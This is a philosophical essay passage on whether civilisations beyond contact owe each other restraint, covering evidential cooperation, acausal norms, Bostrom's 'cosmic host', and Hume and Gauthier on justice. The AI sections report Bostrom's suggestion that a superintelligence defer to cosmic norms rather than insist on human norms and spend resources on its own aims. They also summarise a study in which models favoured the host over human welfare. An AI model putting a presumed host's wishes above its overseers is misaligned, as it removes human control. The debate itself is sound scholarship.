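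The harm from theft is usually spread over many victims. If each thief has one victim, picked at random from N civilisations, A's stealing is evidence of about N × Δ more thefts, but A's expected share of them is still Δ. The calculation changes only if one act sets back the values of many civilisations at once. If it harms k of them, refraining is better when k·Δ·h > g, so for an act that a thousand civilisations would each mind, Δ need only exceed one in 4,000. Oesterheld's calculation, which assumes perfect correlation, has the same form. His agents can each produce some amount of good for themselves or another amount for each of k others, and the total number of agents cancels out. Weak correlations therefore give the strongest reason to refrain when an act offends a great many value systems, as tormenting simulated people perhaps does.

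A large population makes the effect more reliable. If one ball in a thousand in a box is blue, someone who draws many balls is almost certain to get some blue ones. Similarly, someone with a small chance of influencing each of a billion agents is very likely to influence some of them, provided that the chances are largely independent. If they can only influence all of the agents or none, the chance of influencing any stays small.

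If Δ were negative, A's restraint would be evidence of more theft elsewhere. Oesterheld thinks this is unlikely, since learning that one civilisation cooperates would normally raise anyone's estimate of how many do. A population can also contain only a limited amount of negative correlation. When there are two options, if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always make the same choice. The average covariance among n agents choosing between two options can be as high as 1/4 but can't fall below −1/(4(n − 1)), which is close to zero when n is large.

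### Treutlein's bargaining model

These sums leave out the civilisations that share A's values. When A refrains for the sake of B's values, those civilisations probably refrain too, and each one that does forgoes a gain of 1 for A's values. The total loss from restraint therefore grows along with the benefit.

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) offers a way to weigh the two. He imagines n players in separate universes and assigns each a type, which covers its values and circumstances. No player knows the others' types. All players start with the same probabilities for the types, and each updates on its own type, since the existence of one mind of a certain kind is some evidence that there are others. Treutlein also assumes that the players are finite in number, follow evidential decision theory and can permanently bind themselves to a compromise. He doesn't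 try to explain how to find out whether two agents' decisions are linked.

His other main assumption is that the players' contributions to a type's values can be added together. This fits the values of someone who wants as much total happiness as possible, but not those of someone who wants a high average. If there are many players, each player's contribution to its own values in its own universe is then a negligible part of the total. A type benefits from a compromise if it gains more from the other types' cooperation than it loses through its own restraint, with each type weighted by how common the player believes it to be.

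Suppose that the invented theft involves two types of civilisation whose decisions are perfectly linked. Let p be the share of civilisations that A believes hold the other set of values. If everyone stops stealing, A's values gain 4 from each of those civilisations and lose 1 from each that shares A's values. Stopping is therefore better for A when 4p > 1 − p, that is, when p is greater than a fifth.

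Suppose everyone agrees that 90 per cent of civilisations are of one type and 10 per cent of the other. The majority type would lose from a complete end to theft, because it would give up 0.9 per civilisation to gain 0.4. But both types could gain from a partial deal in which the minority never steals and the majority refrains in about 3 to 44 per cent of cases. Rare values therefore get some protection, but much less than common ones.

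The two types still have to settle on a rate without being able to negotiate. Treutlein suggests that a well-known solution from bargaining theory, such as the Nash bargaining solution, could serve as a Schelling point. The Nash solution picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. In its plain form, it would have the majority refrain in about 24 per cent of cases. Oesterheld had proposed that everyone maximise the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions. Treutlein proves that they must do this to reach an outcome that can't be improved for anyone without making someone else worse off. But he argues against choosing the weights by rescaling the utility functions to have equal variance, because that could leave some cooperators worse off than with no compromise.

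Beliefs about how common the other type is can affect the gains in two ways. In Treutlein's example, two types have equal resources, and each can spend some of its own on the other's values, with diminishing returns. The figures below assume that returns grow with the square root of the amount spent.

| Share of civilisations each type believes to be of the other type | Resources spent on the other type's values | Gain over having no deal |
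|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

When each side thinks the other is rarer, it expects help from fewer civilisations, and each of them also gives less. The gains therefore fall roughly with the square of how common each side believes the other to be, which Stuart Armstrong had earlier called the "double decrease". Treutlein finds the gains fall more slowly with logarithmic returns, where the first resources spent on a neglected value do even more good.

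Treutlein also examines which outcomes are stable. In a dependency equilibrium, a concept he takes from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, each player's act has the best expected result given what that act implies about the others. Mutual restraint in the prisoner's dilemma meets this test. Treutlein proves that, in his model, an outcome also meets it if everyone prefers that outcome to the one they would reach by each pursuing their own values. The test therefore allows restraint but does not determine how much.

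Two of Treutlein's results are awkward for anyone hoping that ECL rules out exploitation. The first concerns coalitions. Two players can sometimes do better by making a deal between themselves, which can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. For example, if A and B agree to produce more of something they both quite like and C detests, C loses. Treutlein shows that, if values are additive, there is always some compromise that no coalition would gain by leaving, provided those left out of the coalition would respond with whichever strategy is worst for it, among those that are efficient for themselves. If they would instead go back to pursuing their own values, there may be no such compromise.

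The second concerns what happens without a deal. If everyone would then pursue their own values, bargaining can only help. But a player might strengthen its bargaining position by planning to do something the others would hate if there is no deal. Treutlein finds that the Nash solution can then be worse than the outcome with no cooperation. He thinks coercion ought to be irrelevant to ECL, since nobody makes explicit threats, but he leaves the question open.

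### Who counts as a partner

Oesterheld holds that helping others benefits you superrationally only if they are superrational cooperators too. A committed conqueror would rob A regardless of what reasoning A found convincing, so A's restraint towards the conqueror is no evidence that anyone will show restraint towards A. A known exploiter therefore loses the protection that correlated decisions can provide, even though nobody is punishing it.

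In practice, A can't identify individual exploiters across a horizon and can only guess which values go with which ways of reasoning. If peaceful, superrational civilisations care about wild planets, A has a reason to spare wild planets. A conqueror who happens to love them also benefits, though one whose values nobody else holds gets nothing. Oesterheld accepts that some conquerors will free-ride, because A's decision depends on how many agents its choice is correlated with, regardless of how many others will defect.

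Harmless civilisations can also go unprotected. Like the conqueror, a civilisation that has never thought about correlated decisions, or whose philosophers all accept causal decision theory, is not a partner. ECL gives A no reason to leave it alone unless superrational agents somewhere share its values. An ordinary norm against stealing would protect it regardless of how its inhabitants reason.

Knowing too much about the others can also remove the reason for restraint. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting replies tells a player in Hofstadter's game that 18 of the other 19 will send D. She can now learn almost nothing about the others' choices from her own, so she may as well send D, and if everyone hears something similar, everyone defects. A civilisation that learned a lot about how distant civilisations behave would be in her position.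 A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a forum post answering common objections, contrasted this with acausal trade, where parties want to learn about each other and verify compliance. Oesterheld proposes committing to cooperate before learning such information, which is a form of updateless choice.

### What the view recommends

Nobody can calculate the ideal compromise between all the values in the universe, so advocates offer rules of thumb. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* suggests benefiting other cooperators' value systems when the cost is low, and not hurting them for comparatively little gain. (MSR stands for multiverse-wide superrationality, the original name for ECL.)

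In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden gives similar advice to two groups of people who think about the very long term, those who mainly want to bring about good things and those who mainly want to prevent suffering. He recommends that each group help the other when this takes little sacrifice, and avoid benefiting its own values "at considerable cost to the others' values". He also thinks ECL makes competing for influence less worthwhile. If a supporter of faction A gives up a struggle with faction B to work on something both sides want, they get evidence that B's supporters on some distant planet are doing the same for A.

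Finnveden thinks the weight to give other people's values depends on how strongly one's choice is evidence about people with different values, relative to how strongly it is evidence about people who share one's own. He tentatively puts this ratio at 10 per cent or more for humans with different values. For a randomly chosen alien civilisation, he would be surprised if the weight were more than a half.

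In the invented theft, at a weight of 10 per cent, the victim's loss of 4 counts as 0.4, which is less than the thief's gain of 1, so the thief should go ahead. At 50 per cent the loss counts as 2, so the thief should refrain. The break-even weight is 25 per cent, assuming equal numbers of civilisations on each side. Only the ratio between the correlations matters, so the result would be the same if all of them were a thousand times weaker.

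Finnveden's conclusions about aliens mostly concern AI. He estimates that ECL could make it 1.5 to 10 times more valuable to work on getting misaligned AI systems to treat alien civilisations well, whether or not the two ever meet. The estimate depends partly on his intuition that he would care a little about alien values even without ECL. He describes all this as speculative.

### The objection from causal decision theory

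For a causal decision theorist, the argument fails at the first step because A's restraint has no effect on B. Many philosophers would agree, judging by their answers to Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory recommends taking both. In a survey cited by Oesterheld, about 30 per cent of professional philosophers favoured taking both and 20 per cent favoured taking one, with specialists in decision theory especially likely to take both.

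Oesterheld sides with the minority, largely because of cases involving copies. He also points out that a causal reasoner can sometimes reach the same result by committing in advance. If someone is going to copy her tonight and make the copies play Hofstadter's game tomorrow, she can cause all of them to send C by committing herself to it today. On the many-worlds interpretation, a civilisation that adopts a policy now likewise causes its successors in every later branch to inherit it. That might restrain future branches of Earth from exploiting one another, but the reasoning doesn't extend to a civilisation with a separate origin, because no commitment made here affects it.

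Treutlein also replies that there may be reason to act on the evidential view even if it is probably wrong. If it is right, a single choice is evidence about what happens in an enormous number of places, so the stakes are much higher. This reasoning requires a common scale for comparing the stakes under the two theories. A causal decision theorist can reasonably say that on her theory those distant outcomes aren't at stake in her choice, and that multiplying them by a small probability doesn't change this.

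### Whether the correlation reaches other values

Someone who accepts evidential reasoning may still doubt that it gives them reason to cooperate with agents who have different values. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. He thinks this undermines ECL as a practical guide for humans and early AIs, and probably for advanced superintelligences too.

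Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, makes a similar case, though he now thinks DiGiovanni makes it better. He argues that one person's decision is evidence about another's only if both accept the same decision theory, process information in much the same way, and have come across similar enough evidence. Human reasoning is so unstable that the same person might respond differently to the same argument on another day, or on hearing it from somebody else. The agents most likely to reason as a person does are therefore those with a similar origin, who also tend to share that person's values. He compares this to animals that look and behave exactly alike, which usually inherited the likeness from a common ancestor rather than evolving it separately.

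Oesterheld anticipated part of this. He argued that a decision theory is compatible with all kinds of values, so people can reason alike about cooperation while wanting different things. Finnveden adds that the case for ECL looks much the same whatever one's values are, which suggests that a person's response to it should be similarly good evidence about people who share their values and people who don't. But he concedes that a decision may be the strongest evidence about agents in especially similar situations, and that sharing one's values may be part of what makes a situation similar.

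The instability that Buhler describes might weaken all correlations equally and leave the ratio unchanged, so it doesn't settle the matter alone. The point about common origins is a stronger objection, because if only agents with A's values are closely linked to A, the ratio could easily be below the quarter needed here. Suppose A's refraining makes like-minded civilisations 20 percentage points more likely to refrain and others 2 points more likely. A's values then lose 0.2 for every like-minded civilisation and gain 0.08 for every other, so A should steal.

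Buhler's second objection is that nobody knows what their distant counterparts value, so efforts to help them will probably go wrong. This seems weaker against restraint than against active help. To help distant agents, one must know fairly precisely what they value, but one can avoid torturing simulated people on the much safer guess that many kinds of agent would object to the torture and few would mind the restraint. Knowing what to avoid doesn't raise the ratio, however, and without enough correlation the thief still has no reason of this kind to hold back.

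### If only some civilisations consider the argument

The correlation may also hold only among agents who have thought about ECL. Humanity's decision about how to respond to the argument is some evidence about what others who have faced the same decision do, but probably little evidence about civilisations that steal or refrain out of habit, fear or religion.

Suppose a tenth of civilisations have considered the argument, their decisions match perfectly, and thieves pick victims at random. If A gives up theft altogether, it is worse off, because it forgoes a gain of 1 and avoids an expected loss of only 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The other nine-tenths of potential thieves are unaffected. A benefits if it spares only the values of others who have considered the argument, since each gain of 1 it forgoes then corresponds to an avoided loss of 4. The rarer these civilisations are, the more ECL favours a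 pact among them over a general rule against stealing.

### When the thief gains more than the victim loses

Even with perfect correlation, the argument doesn't prohibit all theft. With h fixed at 4, refraining is worthwhile only if Δ is above 0.5 when the thief would gain 2, or above 0.75 when the thief would gain 3. If the gain is greater than 4, no correlation is high enough. For example, if each theft gains 5, two exact copies who rob each other both finish 1 ahead, so by evidential reasoning they should carry on. This result isn't absurd for exact copies, because both might have agreed to it beforehand. But when the correlation is imperfect, one may steal while the other refrains, and the one who refrains loses 4 without having consented.

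## The claim that distant civilisations already share norms

On the reasoning so far, each civilisation has to work out for itself how closely its choices match those of others, and how much restraint that justifies. Some writers think a newcomer's task is simpler, because distant civilisations already share something like a body of norms, which the newcomer would do well to learn and follow. Critch argued for a version of this in *Acausal normalcy*, three years before his essay on Schelling points. The earlier essay describes norms he thinks civilisations actually support, whereas a cosmic Schelling answer is only what they would say in a guessing game.

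### From trades to norms

Stories about acausal trade usually rely on simulation. Humans simulate aliens, who may be simulating humans simulating them, so each side learns what the other would accept. In Critch's example, humans care about animal welfare and the aliens care about beautiful paperclips. The humans make some beautiful paperclips, and the aliens give some animals happy lives.

Critch agrees that such parties may have something to offer each other, but he thinks one-to-one trade is the wrong focus. Very few civilisations want paperclips. A civilisation that puts the same effort into something many others value can expect all of them to reward it. Suppose, for illustration, that one unit of effort could either make paperclips worth 10 to one kind of civilisation or protect something worth 1 to each of 500 kinds. If rewards are proportional to benefits, the second option earns 50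 times as much.

Civilisations can also agree on what to tolerate, and a rule is as simple to write down as a trade. Some rules could deal with externalities, such as the harms a deal does to those outside it. A civilisation can help shape these rules by refusing certain kinds of trade, which Critch compares to an embargo. He concludes that civilisations with no contact form a society as well as an economy, and that each has some influence over what that society values.

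An embargo could deter theft. Suppose acausal trade with everyone else is worth 5 to the thief. If a quarter of its partners refuse to deal with thieves, it loses 1.25 in trade by stealing, more than the usual gain of 1, so it should refrain. But nobody can identify individual thieves across a horizon, so the embargo falls on every civilisation of a kind the refusers suspect. If they can't distinguish a thief from an honest civilisation of the same kind, the thief loses 1.25 whether it steals or not, so the embargo doesn't deter it.

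### Programs that prove things about each other

Critch's idea that civilisations could agree by proving things about each other is easiest to understand with computer programs. Suppose two programs, A and B, will play the theft game once, and each can read the other's code. If A decides by running B, and B decides by running A, neither will finish. Suppose instead that each program looks for a proof that the other will refrain from stealing, refrains if it finds one, and otherwise steals.

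Although each program's choice depends on the other's, an argument much like the earlier one from Payor's Lemma shows that both refrain. If there were a proof that both programs refrain, each would find it and refrain, so the statement would be true. This can be proved in the programs' own logic. The logician Martin Löb showed that whenever a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", the system can prove the statement itself. Both programs therefore find the proof, and each ends with 0 instead of −3. Critch prefers Payor's Lemma because it needs fewer steps.

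The two programs needn't be identical, and a program with this rule is hard to exploit. If A meets a program that always steals, A finds no proof that the other will refrain (as long as A's logic proves only true statements), so A steals too and ends with −3 instead of −4. If A meets a program that always refrains, A easily finds the proof and refrains too, although it could have stolen without being robbed in return.

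A small change to the rule removes that last protection. Suppose a program refrains from stealing only if it can prove that the other program will refrain towards it and would steal from a program that always steals. If it uses a slightly stronger logic for the second check, it and A still refrain from stealing from each other. But it steals from a program that always refrains, because it can't prove that such a program would steal from one that always steals. A program can therefore cooperate by mutual proof and still exploit anyone who is unconditionally harmless.

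One commenter was unconvinced that proofs are the right model of acausal trade, because searching for them is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the result far beyond such toy programs. As with Payor's Lemma, neither side can check the other's rule across a horizon.

Critch avoids this by having civilisations reason about norms instead of particular partners. A civilisation supports a norm if it concludes that the norm would hold up if all civilisations were considering whether to support it. He thinks this reasoning can finish, as it does for the programs. He also thinks that moral philosophers, and to some extent theologians, have long reasoned in roughly this way.

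This argument is much looser than the proof about programs. A program that finds its proof will refrain because it is written to do so, but people often break norms they find reasonable. Critch acknowledges that humans treat each other badly in many ways, and strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey acausal norms.

### Boundaries and consent

Critch expects respect for boundaries to be among these norms, though he doesn't claim to know what most of them are. By a boundary he means an approximate causal separation between regions of physical space or of something more abstract, such as a computer network. His examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means making one's approach depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. Many people find the rule that people should follow each season's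 fashions shallower than the rule that they should ask before entering someone's home. Critch thinks this is because the fashion rule has nothing to do with a boundary.

Critch expects such norms to be widespread because moral beings couldn't exist or function without boundaries, so nearly all of them should find respecting boundaries agreeable. He leaves the detailed argument for later. One commenter found the idea plausible but far from clear, and complained that Critch had produced little compelling mathematics to support it. Another thought that boundaries on Earth exist because people whose boundaries are violated can cause trouble. If so, they are a poor guide to what civilisations owe to others who can't cause them trouble.

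On Critch's definition, a cosmic horizon is about as complete a boundary as there could be, and nobody can force their way through it. He still suggests a norm for this case, that separate civilisations should get our consent "in some fashion" before invading our surroundings with copies of themselves, or with other ideas or artefacts. Such an invasion would have to go through our own reasoning. Someone on Earth might infer what a distant civilisation wants or threatens to do, and then build something on its behalf.

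The norm therefore fits two of the candidates for theft without contact quite well, because a civilisation that biases our predictions, or gets its way by threats that we infer, is using our resources without our free consent. One commenter mentioned an argument that civilisations would probably coordinate acausally to avoid producing the outcomes their partners most hate, which would prevent them from carrying out such threats. The norm applies less well to free-riding on others' restraint.

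It is also unclear how a civilisation could get consent from people it can never speak to. It could only estimate what they would agree to, and a civilisation that wants to steal is likely to overestimate this. Critch does recommend taking time to reflect on whether to accept any such norm. He expects the norms to allow for this, because every civilisation would probably prefer norms that aren't impossibly hard to discover in the time available.

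### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) describes a different source of cosmic norms, the "cosmic host", which is the entity or entities whose "preferences and concordats dominate at the largest scale". It might consist of civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent AI systems, the operators of a simulation that contains Earth, or gods. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists, because it could exist in several independent ways. If Earth is in a simulation, there is at least one simulator. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories in physics also imply a great many other universes.

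Bostrom thinks the host may care what happens even where it has no physical access. It might wish the inhabitants well, and it might also have strategic reasons. Suppose one member of the host, X, wants something from another member, Y, whose behaviour depends on what Y predicts humans will do. Then X has a reason to care what humans do, even if it has no interest in them for their own sake.

The host could also influence places it can't reach by acting on things in its own territory that people elsewhere care about, and basing what it does on its predictions about those people. For example, it might preserve wild planets in its own region if it predicts that humans, who would like such planets to exist, won't torment simulated minds. People who understand this arrangement have a reason not to torment such minds. The host can't influence people in this way if they care about nothing beyond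 their own horizon.

Bostrom allows for anything from open conflict to complete unity among the host's members, but he describes two ways in which they might come to share norms. Advanced societies might develop in similar directions until they want much the same things. Alternatively, members with different aims might coordinate, either through ordinary dealings or by predicting each other's choices. Even members in conflict might want a rule that ended it, as two countries at war might both welcome an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

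### Reasons for deference

Bostrom gives prudential and moral reasons for respecting cosmic norms. The prudential reason is that our interests may depend on whether we comply. For parties with no contact, this reason applies only if there is indirect influence of the kind just described, or if they might later come within the host's reach.

Some of the moral reasons to defer come from ordinary duties to cooperate. A passenger in a sleeping compartment who is strong enough to close the window may still have a moral reason to leave it open if the others want it open. Guests have reason to follow the rules of the house, and new immigrants have reason to obey the law, even where nobody would catch them breaking it. But these people are all in a place that others share or had a claim to first. A civilisation that has never left its own region is more like somebody at home, so these analogies give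 it less reason to defer.

Two further reasons don't depend on sharing a place. The first is that cosmic norms, or some idealised version of them, might be part of what morality consists of. They would then apply to every civilisation, however isolated, but this argument requires accepting that theory of morality. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), an earlier draft by Bostrom, develops a theory of this kind, in which norms form a hierarchy and cosmic norms belong to a higher morality.

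The other reason is that if moral truths don't depend on what anyone wants or agrees to, the host may know them better than humans do. It surpasses humans in nearly every other field of knowledge. Bostrom recognises that without communication, our only evidence about the host's moral views may be our own thinking about morality. He argues that imagining another observer's perspective can still help, much as someone in a dispute might ask what a neutral party would say. This is good advice for reducing bias, but it gives the host's views no independent weight. People who disagree about whether anyone can wrong a civilisation beyond contact will probably also disagree about what the host thinks.

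### What this means for AI

Bostrom's main practical conclusion is that the makers of a superintelligence have reason to ensure that it becomes a "good cosmic citizen", as parents have reason to raise children who respect their community. It would respect the host's norms and cooperate broadly, without insisting on human norms at all costs. The host's norms may allow it to spend some of its resources on its own purposes. In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics*, Bostrom adds that people may want it to cherish its parents and look after them in their old age, and that a little help might do them a lot of good.

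He also suggests that the host may want humans to build superintelligence, because it would be better than humans at working out the norms and far more capable of acting on them. If it shared the host's aims and concluded that the host would rather it didn't exist, it could shut itself down. So he tentatively thinks the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds one, but might welcome time spent making it safe. All of this assumes that the host exists, cares about this region and would like the result.

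*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a forum post from March 2026, tests how readily current language models adopt this outlook. Its author used models to write 30 scenarios from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth, in which a model chose between human welfare, reducing suffering and the host's presumed wishes. Some models first read a "constitution", a set of principles that assumed either a 10 or a 90 per cent chance that the host exists. The constitutions came from an imagined debate among six delegates, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and a spokesman for the host, according to the project page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*. With no constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro put the host first in 18 per cent of its choices. From that baseline, the 90 per cent constitution raised the share by 17 percentage points and the 10 per cent one lowered it by 15. A constitution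 that didn't mention the cosmos, and only urged choosing policies that similar agents could share, raised it by 25 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 moved only 3 points with the 90 per cent constitution. The author ran most tests only three times and couldn't tell whether the models were reasoning or matching patterns, so the results are weak evidence about the models' dispositions. They are no evidence about whether a host exists or what it wants.

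### How shared norms could form

In an earlier analysis of the cosmic host, the same author breaks Bostrom's argument into five assumptions. Alien civilisations and superintelligences must be rational in some recognisable sense. Some of them must be able to coordinate on a large scale and have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Some of those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. Even if each assumption had an 80 per cent chance of being true given those before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three.

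In this analysis, a norm is a standard that several agents recognise and expect each other to meet, and that they maintain by enforcing it or by showing restraint in return. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort is domination. On this definition, the host could have preferences and the power to get its way without any cosmic norms existing.

The analysis describes three routes by which such norms could form. The first is contact, through trade, negotiation or war. Messages between stars take so long that civilisations might have to agree on lasting policies in advance, and each could check the other's conduct only near their shared border. The second is influence by stronger civilisations over regions they don't govern, which may take fewer resources than conquest. The third is acausal coordination, in which civilisations predict each other's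 policies and choose their own accordingly. According to the analysis, this route is the most speculative because it depends most on the parties being alike.

Fully disconnected civilisations can't use the first route. They can use the second only in Bostrom's indirect form, which relies on prediction and so amounts to a version of the third. That leaves prediction and the possibility that civilisations develop in similar ways. Two examples from the analysis are that there may be few stable ways to govern a technologically advanced society, and that all such societies may want AI advisers they can audit and correct.

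Civilisations that develop independently could become similar without having a norm between them. Two societies might both ban theft at home, yet never think about each other and have no policy towards anyone they can't reach. For a norm to exist between them, each would have to infer that the other exists, expect restraint from it, and take that expectation into account. Many pairs of civilisations may know too little about each other to make any reliable inference. On this account, those pairs would have no norms between them, even if other civilisations did.

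Some advanced civilisations may also take no part. They might hide for fear of attack, have no interest in distant places, or stay nearly inactive for billions of years until the universe is colder and computing is more efficient. Those that wait might later reject whatever the others had agreed. If the host is a small minority of advanced civilisations, it has less claim to represent the cosmos.

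### Whether the norms would forbid exploitation

Even if cosmic norms exist, they may not prohibit exploiting civilisations one can never contact. The best reason to expect a prohibition is that every civilisation is permanently out of contact with nearly all the others, and so exposed to whatever they do unseen. If they could all agree on one rule about typical theft, and each expected to be a victim as often as a thief, they would ban it.

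One commenter on *Acausal normalcy* doubted that anyone on Earth can work out the norms in this way, because human moral philosophy probably has biases specific to humans and the norms may depend on facts about the cosmos that nobody here knows yet. The commenter suggested that most civilisations might, for some reason, hate logarithmic spirals. There would then be a norm against spirals, and humans would be breaking it without knowing.

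Wei Dai raised a serious objection, that much of the acausal economy might consist of AI systems that civilisations created by accident and failed to align with their own values. If so, those systems' preferences would largely determine the norms. Another commenter expected the most influential members to be the ones that expand and use up resources most aggressively, since they would outcompete the others. Critch can reply that even these need boundaries to function, but needing boundaries doesn't commit anyone to respecting the boundaries of those who can't respond.

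The norms might also protect only some civilisations. The commenter who mentioned spirals observed that people usually argue for being nice to others on the grounds that others will be nice in return, which is less persuasive to those with little to fear. It is also unclear who counts as one of the "others". Humans might not be advanced enough to qualify, or other civilisations might regard them as defectors because of how they treat animals, and so consider it acceptable to exploit them. Bostrom leaves this open too, listing several ways the cosmic order might weigh its members, including one vote per civilisation and more votes for the powerful. He says newcomers shouldn't insist on the scheme they like best. Newcomers who accept this advice might have to accept a norm that allows others to exploit them.

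The 2026 analysis lists five norms that cooperative, reflective civilisations might share, but only as a proposal. These civilisations would keep their beliefs accurate, give some moral weight to every being whose interests matter, put preventing extreme suffering first, cooperate with others in proportion to how closely their decisions are linked, and prefer choices they can reverse. The norms on moral weight and suffering would forbid tormenting simulated people, and the norm on moral weight would also give a distant civilisation's losses some weight. But the cooperation norm adds no protection for civilisations that reason quite differently.

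Wei Dai also asked why there should be norms at all. Each civilisation might work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and merge it with everyone else's. They would then all pursue one combined goal, and theft would matter only because it moves resources from one use to another.

If the combined goal is a weighted sum, the weights determine whether it allows the usual theft. Suppose the victim's values have weight w and the thief's have weight 1 − w. The theft raises the total if 1 − w is greater than 4w, which means w is less than a fifth. A merger could therefore forbid theft from most members while permitting it from those with little weight.

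Critch replied that agreeing to merge is itself risky. A civilisation could exaggerate its preferences before the merger. If it claimed that the theft was worth 10 to it, that would outweigh the victim's 4 at equal weights, and the theft would go ahead. A group of civilisations might also unite against the combined goal and overthrow it. Civilisations would need rules about whether, how and how far to merge. Critch regards those as rules about boundaries, so he thinks boundaries are more fundamental than any shared utility function.

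Critch also pointed out that there is more than one way to merge. Suppose a thief gains 5 from a theft and the victim loses 4, and both would have 0 without it. The total is 1, so a simple sum allows the theft. The Nash bargaining solution multiplies gains instead, and allows only outcomes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without a deal. It therefore rules out the theft unless the thief makes up the victim's loss, perhaps by doing something in its own region that the victim values. Critch sees multiplying as closer to having a boundary. But if civilisations would rob each other without a deal, the victim's losses are already included in the baseline from which gains are measured, so the victim is not protected against those losses.

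## The argument that justice ends where mutual advantage ends

A party's power to help or hurt the others largely determines what it can get without a deal. On an old view in political philosophy, whether the others owe it justice also depends on that power. If that view is right, a civilisation can take what it likes from civilisations beyond its horizon without injustice, because nothing they do can ever benefit or harm it.

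### Hume on when justice is useful

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argues that justice exists only because it is useful to society. By justice he mostly means respect for property. He tests the claim by imagining circumstances in which justice has no use. If nature supplied everything without limit, nobody would divide goods into mine and yours, just as nobody now claims to own the air. Property would be equally pointless if everyone cared as much about others as about themselves. Extreme scarcity also suspends the rules of property, so the survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever will keep them alive. Hume concludes that if you make justice useless, "you thereby totally destroy its essence, and suspend its obligation upon mankind".

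In ordinary life, justice is useful because goods are moderately scarce, and because people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fairness. The political philosopher John Rawls later called such conditions "the circumstances of justice".

Hume's version also requires some equality of power. He imagines a species of rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist, or make humans feel their resentment. The "laws of humanity" would oblige humans to treat them gently, but justice wouldn't restrain humans. The creatures would have no property, since they would have to give up whatever humans wanted, and only compassion would protect them. Hume thinks humans plainly stand in this relation to animals.

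He also considers parties who have no dealings with each other. If every human being were self-sufficient and lived alone, nobody would be capable of justice. Once there are families, each needs rules of its own. When several families form a society with no links to any other, the rules extend as far as its borders and lose their force "when carried one step farther". If societies then start to deal with each other for mutual benefit, the rules extend further.

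On this account, rules of justice apply only between groups that already deal with each other. Hume's isolated societies may still meet one day, but two civilisations on opposite sides of a cosmic horizon never will, and neither can make the other feel the effects of its resentment.

Even if justice doesn't apply, tormenting simulated people would still violate what Hume saw as a duty of humanity. But that duty gives much less protection to a civilisation that wants distant planets left wild. Anyone who mines those planets will never see the civilisation's disappointment, and if they lack sympathy for it, on this argument it has no right that they must respect instead.

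### What retaliation can enforce

The usefulness that Hume has in mind can be written as a sum. Suppose A and B meet round after round, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight A gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low if A is impatient or doubts that they will meet again. Stealing gains A an amount g now, but B's retaliation then costs A a net amount L in every later round. Those losses are worth L(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) today, which comes to L·δ/(1 − δ). Refraining therefore pays when

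δ/(1 − δ) · L ≥ g,

or, rearranged, when δ is at least g/(g + L). The table uses the invented gain of g = 1.

| What B can do after a theft | L | Lowest δ at which refraining pays |
|---|---|---|
| Lock up its own goods and rob A every round | 4 | 0.20 |
| Rob A every round, while A goes on robbing B | 3 | 0.25 |
| Withdraw some minor favour | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| Nothing | 0 | None |

The last row covers two different kinds of victim. Hume's weak creatures live alongside their masters, so there will always be a next round and δ may be close to 1, but L is zero because they can't retaliate. A civilisation beyond the horizon may be immensely powerful, but L is again zero because its power can't reach A. On this view, having no contact is the same case as having no power, unless something else, such as a correlation between A's choices and the victim's, takes the place of retaliation.

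Having very little power is very different from having none. If A is patient enough that δ is 0.99, it has reason to spare any neighbour that could reduce its payoff by slightly more than 0.01 a round. Even weak neighbours can therefore expect some restraint from a patient civilisation that will deal with them for a long time.

### Gauthier's conditional cooperator

The formula gives A no reason to honour commitments to B once B can no longer respond. Gauthier offered a different reason in *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983) and developed the theory further in *Morals by Agreement*.

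Gauthier begins with two kinds of choice. Jane wants to go to a party, but only if Brian won't be there. In one version, Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, so Jane only has to estimate whether his father will need him, which doesn't depend on her. Gauthier calls this parametric choice. In the other version, which he calls strategic choice, Brian wants to go only if Jane does, so each has to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. Gauthier thinks egoism fails only in strategic choice.

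The prisoner's dilemma shows how it fails. In the invented theft game, an egoist always steals. Anyone who can tell what he is like will steal from him as well, so he ends up with −3. A conditional cooperator behaves much like the programs that searched for proofs about each other. She refrains from stealing only if she expects the other player to refrain. Two cooperators who recognise each other therefore don't steal from each other, and a cooperator who recognises an egoist does no worse than an egoist would in her place. She gives up the chance to gain 1 by cheating another cooperator, but if she were the sort of person to take that chance, a cooperator who recognised this would steal from her too.

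Gauthier points out that this argument applies even to someone who will face such a choice only once in her life, provided she and the other player can read each other's dispositions. It doesn't depend on reputation or on meeting again.

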